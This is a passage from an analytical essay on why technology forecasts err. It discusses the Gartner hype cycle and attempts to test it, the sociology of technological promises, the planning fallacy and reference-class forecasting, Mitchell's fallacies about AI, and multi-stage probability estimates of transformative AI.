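*M*(*t*) = *m* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *c*)))

Here *t* is the time in years. In the formula for hype, *h* is the height of the peak, *p* is the year of the peak, and *w* is its width. In the formula for maturity, *m* is the final level, *c* is the year in which the technology reaches half that level, and *k* is the steepness of the climb. The hype cycle is the sum, *H*(*t*) + *M*(*t*).

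Suppose hype peaks at 100 in year 2 with a width of one year, and maturity climbs toward 60, reaching half that level in year 7 with a steepness of 1.

| Year | Hype | Maturity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 61 | 1 | 62 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| 12 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The sum peaks in year 2, bottoms out around year 5 and then levels off near 60. The trough exists only because hype fades before the technology matures. If the technology got halfway to maturity in year 3 instead of year 7, the sum in year 5 would be 54, and the trough would almost disappear.

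If the technology never matured, *m* would be zero and the sum in year 3 would be 61 instead of 62. The fall from the peak would look almost the same for a technology that was going to transform an industry as for one that was going to vanish, so the first half of the hype cycle is almost no help in predicting the second.

Adding hype and maturity also requires a common scale, which they don't have. The heights of 100 and 60 are therefore arbitrary, and other choices would put the plateau above the peak. Gartner's single line mostly tracks attention on the left and adoption on the right, but the drawing doesn't show where it switches from one to the other.

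### Attempts to test the cycle

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer, two design researchers at Stanford, compared Gartner's placements with outside data. Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009 contained 46 technologies. Steinert and Leifer checked three of them (tidal power, solar photovoltaics and a method of generating electricity from gasified fuel) against counts of news articles, as a measure of visibility, and search requests, as a measure of user interest. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to adopt an explicit mathematical model so that it could measure what it was plotting. Three technologies from one industry make a small test, but the criticism of the method doesn't depend on the sample.

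Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the model in *The hype cycle model* because companies were relying on its supposed ability to forecast how technologies develop. They looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. Both papers mainly concern whether Gartner's method is sound, not how many technologies finish the cycle.

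Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who had spent twenty years bringing software to market, could find no useful retrospective on Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies, so he wrote one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) traces what became of the technologies on the charts. Those on the first chart, from 1995, had widely varying outcomes. Object-oriented programming became so common that it is taken for granted, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition, which had looked nearly finished, took decades longer. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared over the years, Mullany found only a handful that had moved through the cycle in anything like the expected way.

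Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. Gerard quotes passages in which Mullany blames memory for the impression that it does. He argues that people remember their past predictions as better than they were, and that they remember the technologies that survived because those are all around them.

In 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work in a column, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It used Gartner's placements and its own calculations to trace technologies over time. Perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not rise again.

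Together, these two estimates suggest that about half of all technologies enter the trough, although Gartner called that disappointment inevitable. The column doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows if four in ten of the technologies that enter the trough recover and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies. The other half either succeed or fade without a crash. The estimates are rough, and the calculation assumes that rising again means reaching widespread use.

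The column gives examples of each path. Railways fit the curve well. Britons including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought railway shares before the crash, and the companies then used the money they had raised to build the network. Cloud computing, solar power and social media grew without a general bust. Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet around blockchains), home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes went from excitement to disappointment and had not recovered.

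A technology that had not come back when it was counted may still do so. Any count of this kind is likely to understate recoveries because the newest entries have had the least time to recover. In 2003 Linden and Fenn named three technologies that seemed to be perpetually emerging: biometrics, artificial intelligence and video on demand. They also listed video on demand as a ghost. All three have since reached mass use, but a count made in 2003 would have recorded them as unfinished or failed.

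Even so, the estimate of six in ten is the most useful number available for judging a claim that a technology in the trough is bound to recover. On that record alone, the claim is probably wrong.

### Why the counts are uncertain

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that it is hard to say much definitive about the hype cycle because the data are "vibe-based". Gartner described the vertical axis as "visibility" in 2003 and has more recently described it as "expectations". These differ, since a technology can get daily news coverage because people have stopped expecting anything from it. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* reports that Gartner uses stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries to help position an innovation. All three are measurable, but an outsider would also need to know how much weight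 the analysts give each one to check where they placed an innovation.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen had a similar difficulty when they tried to measure the ups and downs of AI itself. They collected 16 published drawings of AI's history and rescaled each to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest. All the drawings showed 2000 to 2010 as an AI winter, and none included the semantic web, a project to make web pages readable by software agents, even though research on it was booming in that decade. The rescaling also distorts the comparison, because a drawing's lowest point becomes −10 whether it shows a mild dip or a collapse.

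The horizontal axis, which represents time, is also imprecise. Linden and Fenn's three speeds range from two years to twenty. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Fenn, told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. Gartner now says that it often takes three to five. With a range that wide, a technology is almost never late enough to be evidence against the model.

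Technologies also disappear between one chart and the next, or skip stages. Gerard points out that "smartphone" appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. A missing technology has not necessarily failed, because Gartner profiles about 2,000 technologies and frameworks each year and picks a small "must-know" set for its main chart of emerging technologies. But the main chart alone doesn't show whether the technology failed, matured or was dropped for something more interesting.

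Relabeling makes counting harder still. Linden and Fenn describe technologies that split, merge or end up as a feature of another product. In their example, machine learning and statistical regression merged into "data mining" in the 1990s. A researcher could score this as two failures, one success or a single technology that changed its name. The semantic web is similarly hard to score. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen trace its standards into today's knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, and a Gartner analyst has described knowledge graphs as reaching the plateau.

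Gerard mainly objects to how people use the hype cycle. He writes that Bitcoin and blockchain promoters regularly cited it as proof that a slump was temporary and that a recovery would follow. He considers the trough the worst time to make this argument, because promoters then have no evidence that the technology will recover. The two-curve model supports his point. Near the bottom, hype has gone and maturity has barely begun to show, so the curve looks much the same whether or not the technology will recover.

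Misusing the hype cycle doesn't discredit the technologies themselves, and skeptics can misuse it too. A skeptic who sees a peak and says a crash must follow is relying on the same curve, and would have been wrong about cloud computing.

### Gartner's defense

Gartner says the chart helps companies time their decisions. It advises companies that can tolerate failed investments to consider moving early, more cautious ones to insist on a cost-benefit analysis, and those with too many unanswered questions to wait until others have shown results. Linden and Fenn warned against adopting a technology just because it is fashionable or ignoring it just because it no longer is. They also recommended other tools for setting priorities inside a company, such as scorecards that rate technologies against each other.

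Gartner also admits that technologies fail. According to Gerard, a late-2018 edition of its guide has a category for innovations that will be "obsolete before plateau". Linden and Fenn had written about extinct technologies fifteen years earlier, so the admission is older than Gerard's account suggests. The company's current description of the cycle also says that some innovations "fall off along the way". But Gartner has always drawn the cycle as a single line, with no branch for failure.

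The defense is only partly convincing. Ignoring fashion is sound advice whatever shape the curve has. But the advice to look again at a technology in the trough, because solid products are starting to appear, depends on identifying the minority that will recover. Fosdick originally suggested looking for companies that already use the technology in their daily work and can show what it did for them, which helps a buyer more here than the curve does.

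### Where Gartner places AI

Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a talk for its clients, placed generative AI just past the peak and heading into the trough. Computer vision had already reached the plateau. Systems of cooperating AI agents were still early in the climb to the peak, though the speaker expected them to move quickly.

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents and "AI-ready data" at the Peak of Inflated Expectations on its hype cycle chart for artificial intelligence, and named them as the two fastest-advancing technologies there. *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* described companies turning from the hype around generative AI to the groundwork needed to use AI at scale.

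Agents were still at the peak in May 2026, when Gartner ThinkCast's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI* (2026), an episode of the company's podcast, called them probably the most hyped technology in business computing and their long-term potential "just as real". By then Gartner had given agents their own chart. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* lists platforms for building agents, platforms for managing them and frameworks for communication as separate entries that mature at different speeds. Separate entries may help buyers, but they will make it harder to say in ten years whether "AI agents" completed the cycle. Agents had also been through the hype cycle before, since Linden and Fenn included "intelligent agents" in their list of phoenix technologies in 2003.

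On the wider AI chart, Gartner (2026) reported in October that investment remained strong and that companies still got uneven value from it. Gartner said the main question for companies had shifted from whether they could build with AI to whether they could account for what their AI was doing and what it cost.

A technology's place in the trough describes its customers' experience. In Gartner's current definition, the original excitement has worn off and early adopters report performance problems and a low return on their investment. Those reports are some evidence about the technology, because buyers would make them if a system kept failing at the work they wanted it to do. But buyers would also make them if the system worked and they had poor data, untrained staff or no use for the output.

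They also don't show whether the systems are improving. Linden and Fenn wrote that vendors keep improving their products throughout the trough, using what they learn from early customers. In the numerical example, maturity rises about eighteenfold between year 2 and year 5, while the total falls from 100 to 8. Similarly, Gartner moved generative AI off the peak while AI capabilities were advancing faster than most forecasters had expected.

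Surveys of companies need the same care. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organizations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach, and that roughly 11% did not know what their own department had spent on AI in 2025. These figures reflect how companies are managed as much as the technology itself. By the thresholds in the 2003 report, 22% would put AI on the slope, well past the trough and not far from the plateau. However, the survey covers all kinds of AI, and scaling across a company is a stricter test than adoption.

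*Has the AI hype peaked?*, by researchers at the Spanish business school Esade, disputed Gartner's placement of generative AI. It used publicly available data and concluded that the technology's popularity was still growing, when Gartner had it sliding into the trough. Both could be right, because public interest can grow while the companies that bought early are disappointed with the returns. A chart with one vertical axis cannot show interest and satisfaction moving in opposite directions.

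## Why promised dates are set too early

People who build a technology tend to expect it sooner than outsiders do. Armstrong's recount showed this for people trying to build general intelligence. But for inventions that did arrive, technology forecasters in general predicted dates that were too late as often as too early.

Developers may promise dates that are too early because an early date attracts money and staff, or because planning a job in detail makes it look shorter than it will be. Readers can ignore a date chosen for effect, but an honest underestimate is still informative, and they can use past overruns to correct it.

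### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists study the effects that promises have in the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argued that many ventures depend on promise for their momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and investors must keep paying. By 2006, this approach had become a small research field, and Borup, Brown and colleagues wrote a journal editorial on it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

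One of its central ideas, that people turn promises into requirements, comes from Van Lente's (1993) doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*. He saw this happen in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the steps. Researchers offer a vague picture of a possible world. Once others accept it, they ask for specific functions, and these define a "protected space", meaning a funded project whose members can work toward the promise. The results lead to a new round of promises and requirements. The gap between promise and performance may shrink with each round, but it doesn't always.

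Suppose a laboratory tells a ministry that robots could help care for elderly people within ten years. The ministry funds a program and asks for a robot that can lift a patient by year five. The ten-year estimate began as a guess, but salaries and a midterm review now depend on it. Anyone in the laboratory who comes to think 20 years is more realistic has a good reason to keep quiet, and another laboratory applying the next year will struggle to win support if it offers 20.

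Competition can produce dates that are too early even if every bidder is honest. Suppose five laboratories bid for a grant for a project that will take ten years. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of three years. If the errors follow a bell curve, the shortest of the five estimates will average about 6.5 years. A funder who picks the fastest plan will therefore tend to pick one that is three or four years too short.

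Funders and politicians also ask for more certainty than researchers have. *Great Expectations*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that funders now routinely want an estimate of the work's economic impact, and that scientists competing for publication try to "rhetorically overbid" each other. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then prime minister of Denmark, asked a gathering of climate scientists for "fixed targets and certain figures" and not too much about uncertainty and risk.

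A promise also needs a problem to solve. Joly recalls in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that in the 1980s promoters of genetically modified organisms offered them as the answer to world hunger and many deadly diseases. To make this credible, molecular biologists described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Promoters often stress urgency too, particularly in Europe, where they warn that latecomers will be shut out of the market. Urgency favors early dates, because a solution due in forty years is harder to fund now. It also spreads promises between countries, as when the United States and Britain answered Japan's Fifth Generation project with programs of their own.

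None of these accounts measures how many years earlier the pressure makes promised dates. The case studies show people using promises to win support, which makes the mechanism believable, but they don't compare the dates researchers give to funders with the dates they give in private.

### Promises too distant or too broad to check

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at some undefined point far in the future. Hardly anyone can verify such a promise now, whereas customers soon find out whether a product promised for next year exists. Deep hype can hold attention and attract investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which depends on a brief window of excitement.

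Belsunces Gonçalves draws on statements and documents from people leading the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), who leave open what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. This vagueness helps promoters because each investor can imagine the version they want. It also helps a promise survive disappointment, since promoters can rename a general technology or find another use for it. That is much harder for the makers of something as specific as insulin if it fails.

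Joly noticed the same advantage in "biotechnology". The word covers recombinant proteins, gene therapy, genomics and stem cells, so promoters can renew the general promise with each new technology. But when gene therapy failed, the US Food and Drug Administration and others began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

Deep hype better explains why some promises have no clear date than why dates are too early. Promoters who need money now have a reason to name a near year, but they are less likely to be proved wrong if they name a distant year or none at all. A date about twenty years away is a workable compromise, and forecasters of human-level AI have chosen that distance most often. But many of those forecasters had nothing to sell, so their choice is weak evidence of a motive.

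A statement about the distant future isn't necessarily deep hype either. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast covered the next twenty years, but it included a probability and a definition that readers could argue about. Belsunces Gonçalves shows that vagueness is useful to AI companies, but this doesn't show that their leaders don't believe what they say.

### Inevitability and the money behind it

A promise has more force when people think the technology will come whatever they do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides participants in the AGI debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt that it can or will. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it only likely. Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists and skeptics disagree mainly about how technology develops over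 long periods, and much less about the technical details of AI.

The belief in inevitable acceleration is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vernor Vinge wrote that the arrival of superhuman intelligence was more certain than the technical processes that would bring it about. By 1993, the year of his forecast in the Archive, he was also arguing that it would happen because superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first.

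The belief that someone will build AGI regardless can help bring about a race to build it. A company that believes this will see little point in holding back and a large reward for being first. It then has to compete for researchers and money with equally ambitious rivals, and a cautious timetable makes both harder to attract.

Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI raised the largest funding round ever by a private technology startup while experts still disagreed about whether AGI was feasible. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital projects, much of it on data centers for AI.

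Spending on this scale is some evidence that the companies believe their own promises, since they could have made them without spending the money, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated that self-driving companies and their investors had spent about $100 billion over the previous decade. Uber, Lyft and Argo AI had all given up by then.

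Skeptics and pessimists can have motives too. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some executives who warn about AI want regulations that would keep out new competitors. Geoffrey Hinton attributed his fear of AI partly to being "mildly depressed".

A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will have a certain product by 2030. The chief executive would announce it for 2030 with a probability of 95% if the work were on course, and 90% if it were not. After the announcement, the reader's estimate should be

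0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.21

The announcement moved the estimate by only one percentage point because it was very weak evidence, but it gave the reader no reason to go below the original 20%. People who "discount" a promise often go below their original estimate, treating the executive's motive as evidence that the product will fail.

### Promises that help to fulfill themselves

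Exaggerated expectations can also be useful. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls promises indispensable to innovation because they keep attracting money and people, provided innovators calibrate them against actual progress. Joly compares these promises to sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a bank that collapses because depositors expect it to.

Computer chips are the best-known case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. From the early 1990s American chipmakers published a joint roadmap, which later became international and continued until 2016. It set out how small components would have to be in each generation of chips, when that generation was due, and which technical problems still had no known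 solution.

The roadmap helped because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. A firm that needed years to develop a printing machine could start work expecting suppliers of chemicals and test equipment to be ready at the same time. Each chipmaker also expected its competitors to keep to the schedule and feared falling behind. Companies therefore coordinated their investment around the same date, which made them more likely to meet it.

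Technologies also improve with use. Producers' costs fall as output grows, users learn what works, and other firms make complementary products. Joly adds that alternatives nobody supports early on can stop being viable. A promise may therefore come true partly because it drew money away from rival technologies, and it will later look like a good forecast.

Expectations can help fulfill themselves only within limits. Unlike fusion researchers in the 1950s, chipmakers already had a working process and could see the next few improvements. Even so, processor clock speeds stopped rising at their old rate in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot, although the number of components kept growing. A promise about AI that is backed by spending on data centers will help fulfill itself to the extent that more computing produces better systems, but much less if progress depends on an idea that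 nobody has had.

### The planning fallacy

Students also finish work late, although they have no investors to impress. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would hand it in. The students also predicted when they would hand it in if everything went as well as it could, and if everything went as badly as it could.

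| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went well | 27.4 |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The students' realistic estimate for finishing their theses was only about a week longer than their best case, and the theses took 64% longer than the realistic estimate. Only about 30% of the students finished by their realistic date, and fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date.

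In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a task. They mostly described the steps ahead and seldom mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. When the experimenters had them recall past tasks and connect those to the present one, the optimistic bias disappeared. People predicting someone else's finishing date tended to choose dates that were too late. This fits the difference between builders and outside forecasters, but it also shows that outsiders can overcorrect.

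In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes how he and others writing a school textbook on decision-making underestimated the time they needed. They estimated that it would take another one and a half to two and a half years. One of them, an expert on curricula, had given an estimate in that range, but when Kahneman asked him how similar groups had done, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. The group kept to its original plan and finished eight years later.

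The expert had all the relevant knowledge but had not used it. Psychologists say he had taken the "inside view", which means predicting from the details of the plan. Taking the "outside view" means setting those details aside and looking at what happened to similar projects. That would have revealed a serious risk of never finishing, which no estimate of the remaining work would have shown.

### Large projects and reference classes

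Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found the same pattern where much more money was at stake. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In a later book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg drew on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

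Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002 that planners were lying. Their main reason was that estimates had not improved in 70 years, although people who make honest mistakes should learn from them. The argument is good but not decisive. Kahneman's expert knew about a long series of delays and still planned as if they did not apply to him, so people can fail to learn without meaning to deceive. The estimates for chosen projects can also be too low even when planners are honest, because officials pick the projects with the lowest estimates, as in the example of the five laboratories.

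Reference-class forecasting corrects an estimate regardless of what caused the error. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and uses the distribution of those overruns to adjust the new estimate. An early use was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh, with an estimated base cost of £255 million. Judging by past rail projects, the planners would need to add 57%, for a total of about £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. The method also works for dates. If 80% of comparable projects took no more than twice the promised time, a project promised in five years has roughly an 80% chance of finishing within ten.

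An estimate based on similar past projects depends heavily on which projects count as similar. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, the average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power plants and 1% for solar plants. They explain the difference largely by repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels. A cost estimate for a power station would therefore be very different if the reference class was all power stations rather than only those of the same type.

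Choosing past projects to compare with is even harder for AI. Most of Flyvbjerg's projects used methods that engineers already understood, so their overruns may be a poor guide to research that has no agreed plan. The planning fallacy applies best to a company's promise to finish a particular product. Many AI forecasts instead extend a measured trend and involve no plan of the forecaster's own, so the planning fallacy gives little reason to expect their dates to be too early. Progress was faster than most forecasts of AI capability made between 2022 and 2025.

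### The first-step fallacy

Even someone who corrects for the planning fallacy may misjudge how far the work has come. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, described the "first-step fallacy", a term that came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that AI has been moving along a continuous path toward general intelligence, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

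The attempt to simulate a worm shows how the mistake produces early dates. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have mapped the connections between them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recall that leaders of the OpenWorm project, which set out to simulate the animal, expected to succeed by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest. Journalists wrote about the project as a possible first sign of machines surpassing people. In 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. The map was an achievement, but it left out things the researchers needed to know, and they couldn't tell how many.

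The fallacy is easier to identify afterwards. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives three examples of systems that people hailed as a first step: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue fits the fallacy well because its methods were of little use for other tasks. GPT-3 doesn't fit, because its successors use the same basic technique, together with further training, and now write software and prove new theorems. Dreyfus's argument shows that a first step need not lead anywhere, but it provides no way to tell in advance which steps will.

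### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed the first-step fallacy as one of four mistakes that make AI researchers overconfident. She described it as the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.

Another reason is the belief that what is easy for people must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests or at checkers but could not match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He argued that evolution has refined our senses and movements for a billion years, so well that we don't notice how hard perceiving and moving are, while deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. Mitchell thought that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had overlooked this in 2016, when he suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental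 task that takes a person less than a second.

Mitchell took the idea of "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may convince himself that it understands, and proposed calling it "G0034" instead to see if anyone would still think so. Mitchell applied the same complaint to tests. By 2021 machines had beaten human scores on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, so anyone who took the names literally would have thought machines could already read. But the benchmarks covered only narrow versions of those skills, and machines could often score well by using statistical shortcuts.

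The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell drew on research into embodied cognition, which holds that human thought depends on having a body that senses and acts. If so, matching the brain's computing power would not be enough to match human intelligence. Her example of the fallacy was Hinton, who had said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections. The largest networks then had billions, and he trusted the "hardware people" to make up the difference.

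AI has since overtaken several of her examples, though not all:

- **Conversation.** She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. Chatbots now do it routinely.
- **Documents.** Networks have passed a trillion connections, and they can summarize long documents and answer detailed questions about them. They learned to do so without bodies, much as Hinton expected.
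- **New tasks.** She described the transfer of learning to new situations as an open problem. Language models now take on many tasks that nobody trained them for specifically, using only written instructions.
- **Self-driving cars.** None of the promises for 2020 came true, as she said. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying passengers, with remote human helpers.
- **Housekeeping robots.** These are still not in general use, and her point about physical skills holds up best here.

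She called charades far beyond any AI of the time, but it is a mixed case because half the game is acting. Ng's claim about one-second tasks looks better than it did in 2021 for images, speech and text, and worse for tasks that require hands.

Mitchell was often right about particular errors, but her analysis was a poor guide to timing. She drew on Moravec's observation to group conversation with walking down a crowded sidewalk, since people do both without effort. Conversation proved much easier to automate, partly because the internet holds an enormous record of people writing to each other and no comparable record of people moving about. Her four fallacies are reasons a forecast might be too early, but she did not test whether people who avoid them set more accurate dates. A reader who relied on them in 2021 would have expected several of these abilities to arrive later than they did.

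### Multiplying the chances of each stage

Plans with many stages look safer than they are. Suppose a project has five stages, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the whole project is on time only if all five are. If the stages are independent, the chance is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A project can be likely to finish late even when each of its stages is likely to finish on time. For a project with five independent stages to have an 80% chance of finishing on time, each stage needs about a 96% chance. People who judge a plan by asking whether each step seems likely will therefore set the final date too early.

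A project is more likely to finish every stage on time if the stages share a cause than if they are independent. Suppose half of all projects have a good team, which finishes each stage on time with a probability of 95%, and half have a poor one, with a probability of 65%. The average is still 80% per stage, but the chance of finishing all five on time is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, or 44%. Early success suggests that the team is good, so after four stages have finished on time, the fifth has a 90% chance of doing so. If the stages always succeeded or failed together, the chance for the whole project would be 80%.

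A project is more likely to finish on time if there is another way around an obstacle. With two independent methods for each of five stages, both 80% likely to work in time, every stage has a 96% chance of success and the whole project has an 82% chance. Multiplying the probabilities for only one method per stage leaves these alternatives out.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used such a chain in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They asked whether AI would do nearly all valuable work by 2043 for $25 an hour or less, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

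| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
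| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

They acknowledged that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, and said they had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they assumed that chip factories would go up far faster, and the risks of war and regulation would be higher, in a world on course for transformative AI. They compared technological progress to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some paths. A traveler needs only one clear path, but can't tell from the start of a path whether it goes all the way through.

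The defense works better for some steps than for others. Learning faster than humans may be unnecessary if developers can train one system slowly and then copy it a million times. Robots are necessary under the contest's definition of transformative AI, which covers nearly all valuable tasks, but AI might not need cheap robots to pass Karnofsky's test about the work of human scientists.

The lowest figure, 16%, depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, although they allowed that AI might need far fewer or far more. According to a 2020 report that Mitchell quotes, 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Raising the 16% to 60% would bring the total to only 1.5%, so the low result doesn't come from a single pessimistic number.

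Correlation matters more. The first five steps, which concern technology and production, have a combined probability of 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that early AI systems speed up research so much that each of the first five steps becomes 90% likely. With the same risk of derailment, that possibility alone contributes

0.10 × 0.9⁵ × 0.38 = 0.022

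or about 2%, more than five times their total for all possible worlds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider this kind of acceleration. They expected AI to speed up robotics but doubted that it would do the same for computer hardware, where the physics of semiconductors limits energy efficiency. A reader who gives even modest odds to broad acceleration will reach a much higher figure without disputing any other part of their argument.

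## When each further step is harder than the last

A plan can also run late because its last stages take much more work than its first. Anyone who estimates the remaining time from the progress so far will then expect the plan to finish too early, even if every stage succeeds. Novella blamed this mistake for much of the disappointment with self-driving cars and fusion power.

### Linear and non-linear difficulty

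Difficulty is linear if each equal step of progress costs the same effort as the one before. If one step costs *a*, then *n* steps cost

*E*(*n*) = *a* · *n*

Difficulty is non-linear if each equal step costs more effort than the one before. Often the cost grows by a constant factor *r*, so the steps cost *a*, *ar*, *ar*² and so on. Together, *n* of them cost

*E*(*n*) = *a* · (*r*ⁿ − 1) / (*r* − 1)

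In his essay for The NESS (the New England Skeptical Society), Novella asked readers to imagine a football field on which each ten-yard segment is twice as long as the one before. The first segment is 10 yards long, the tenth is 5,120, and the whole field is 10,230. A runner who has finished nine of the ten segments has covered 5,110 yards and is just short of halfway.

Suppose the runner keeps a steady five yards per second. The first nine segments take about 17 minutes, or just under two minutes each on average. The last segment takes another 17 minutes, though a spectator counting segments would expect it to take about two.

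In *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future*, Novella and colleagues suggest doubling or even tripling an estimated timeline. On this field, doubling would work well for a spectator who estimates the total time after nine segments, because the true total is 1.8 times that estimate. After five segments, the runner has been going for about a minute and seems to need one more, but the whole race takes 34 minutes, so even tripling the estimate would fall far short. A fixed correction therefore works only if the forecaster knows roughly how much of the difficulty remains.

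The picture changes if the runner speeds up. Suppose the runner's speed doubles with each segment. Every segment then takes two seconds, the race lasts 20 seconds, and the spectator's linear estimate is exactly right. In general, if the runner starts at speed *v* and multiplies it by *g* at each new segment, segment *k* takes

*t*(*k*) = (*a* / *v*) · (*r* / *g*)ᵏ⁻¹

If *g* is smaller than *r*, each segment takes longer than the previous one. If they are equal, progress is steady, and if *g* is larger, progress accelerates. Even a runner who gets 50% faster with every segment would need 13 times as long for the last segment as for the first.

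Any predicted date therefore depends on how fast effort grows relative to difficulty. Novella himself wrote that both can grow geometrically and that the outcome is hard to extrapolate. But his football field example shows only the difficulty, and he did not base its factor of two on any measurement. Since the 1930s, economists and engineers have collected enough data on some technologies to estimate both.

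### How much research each step takes

The best-known measurements concern computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research that went into it. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

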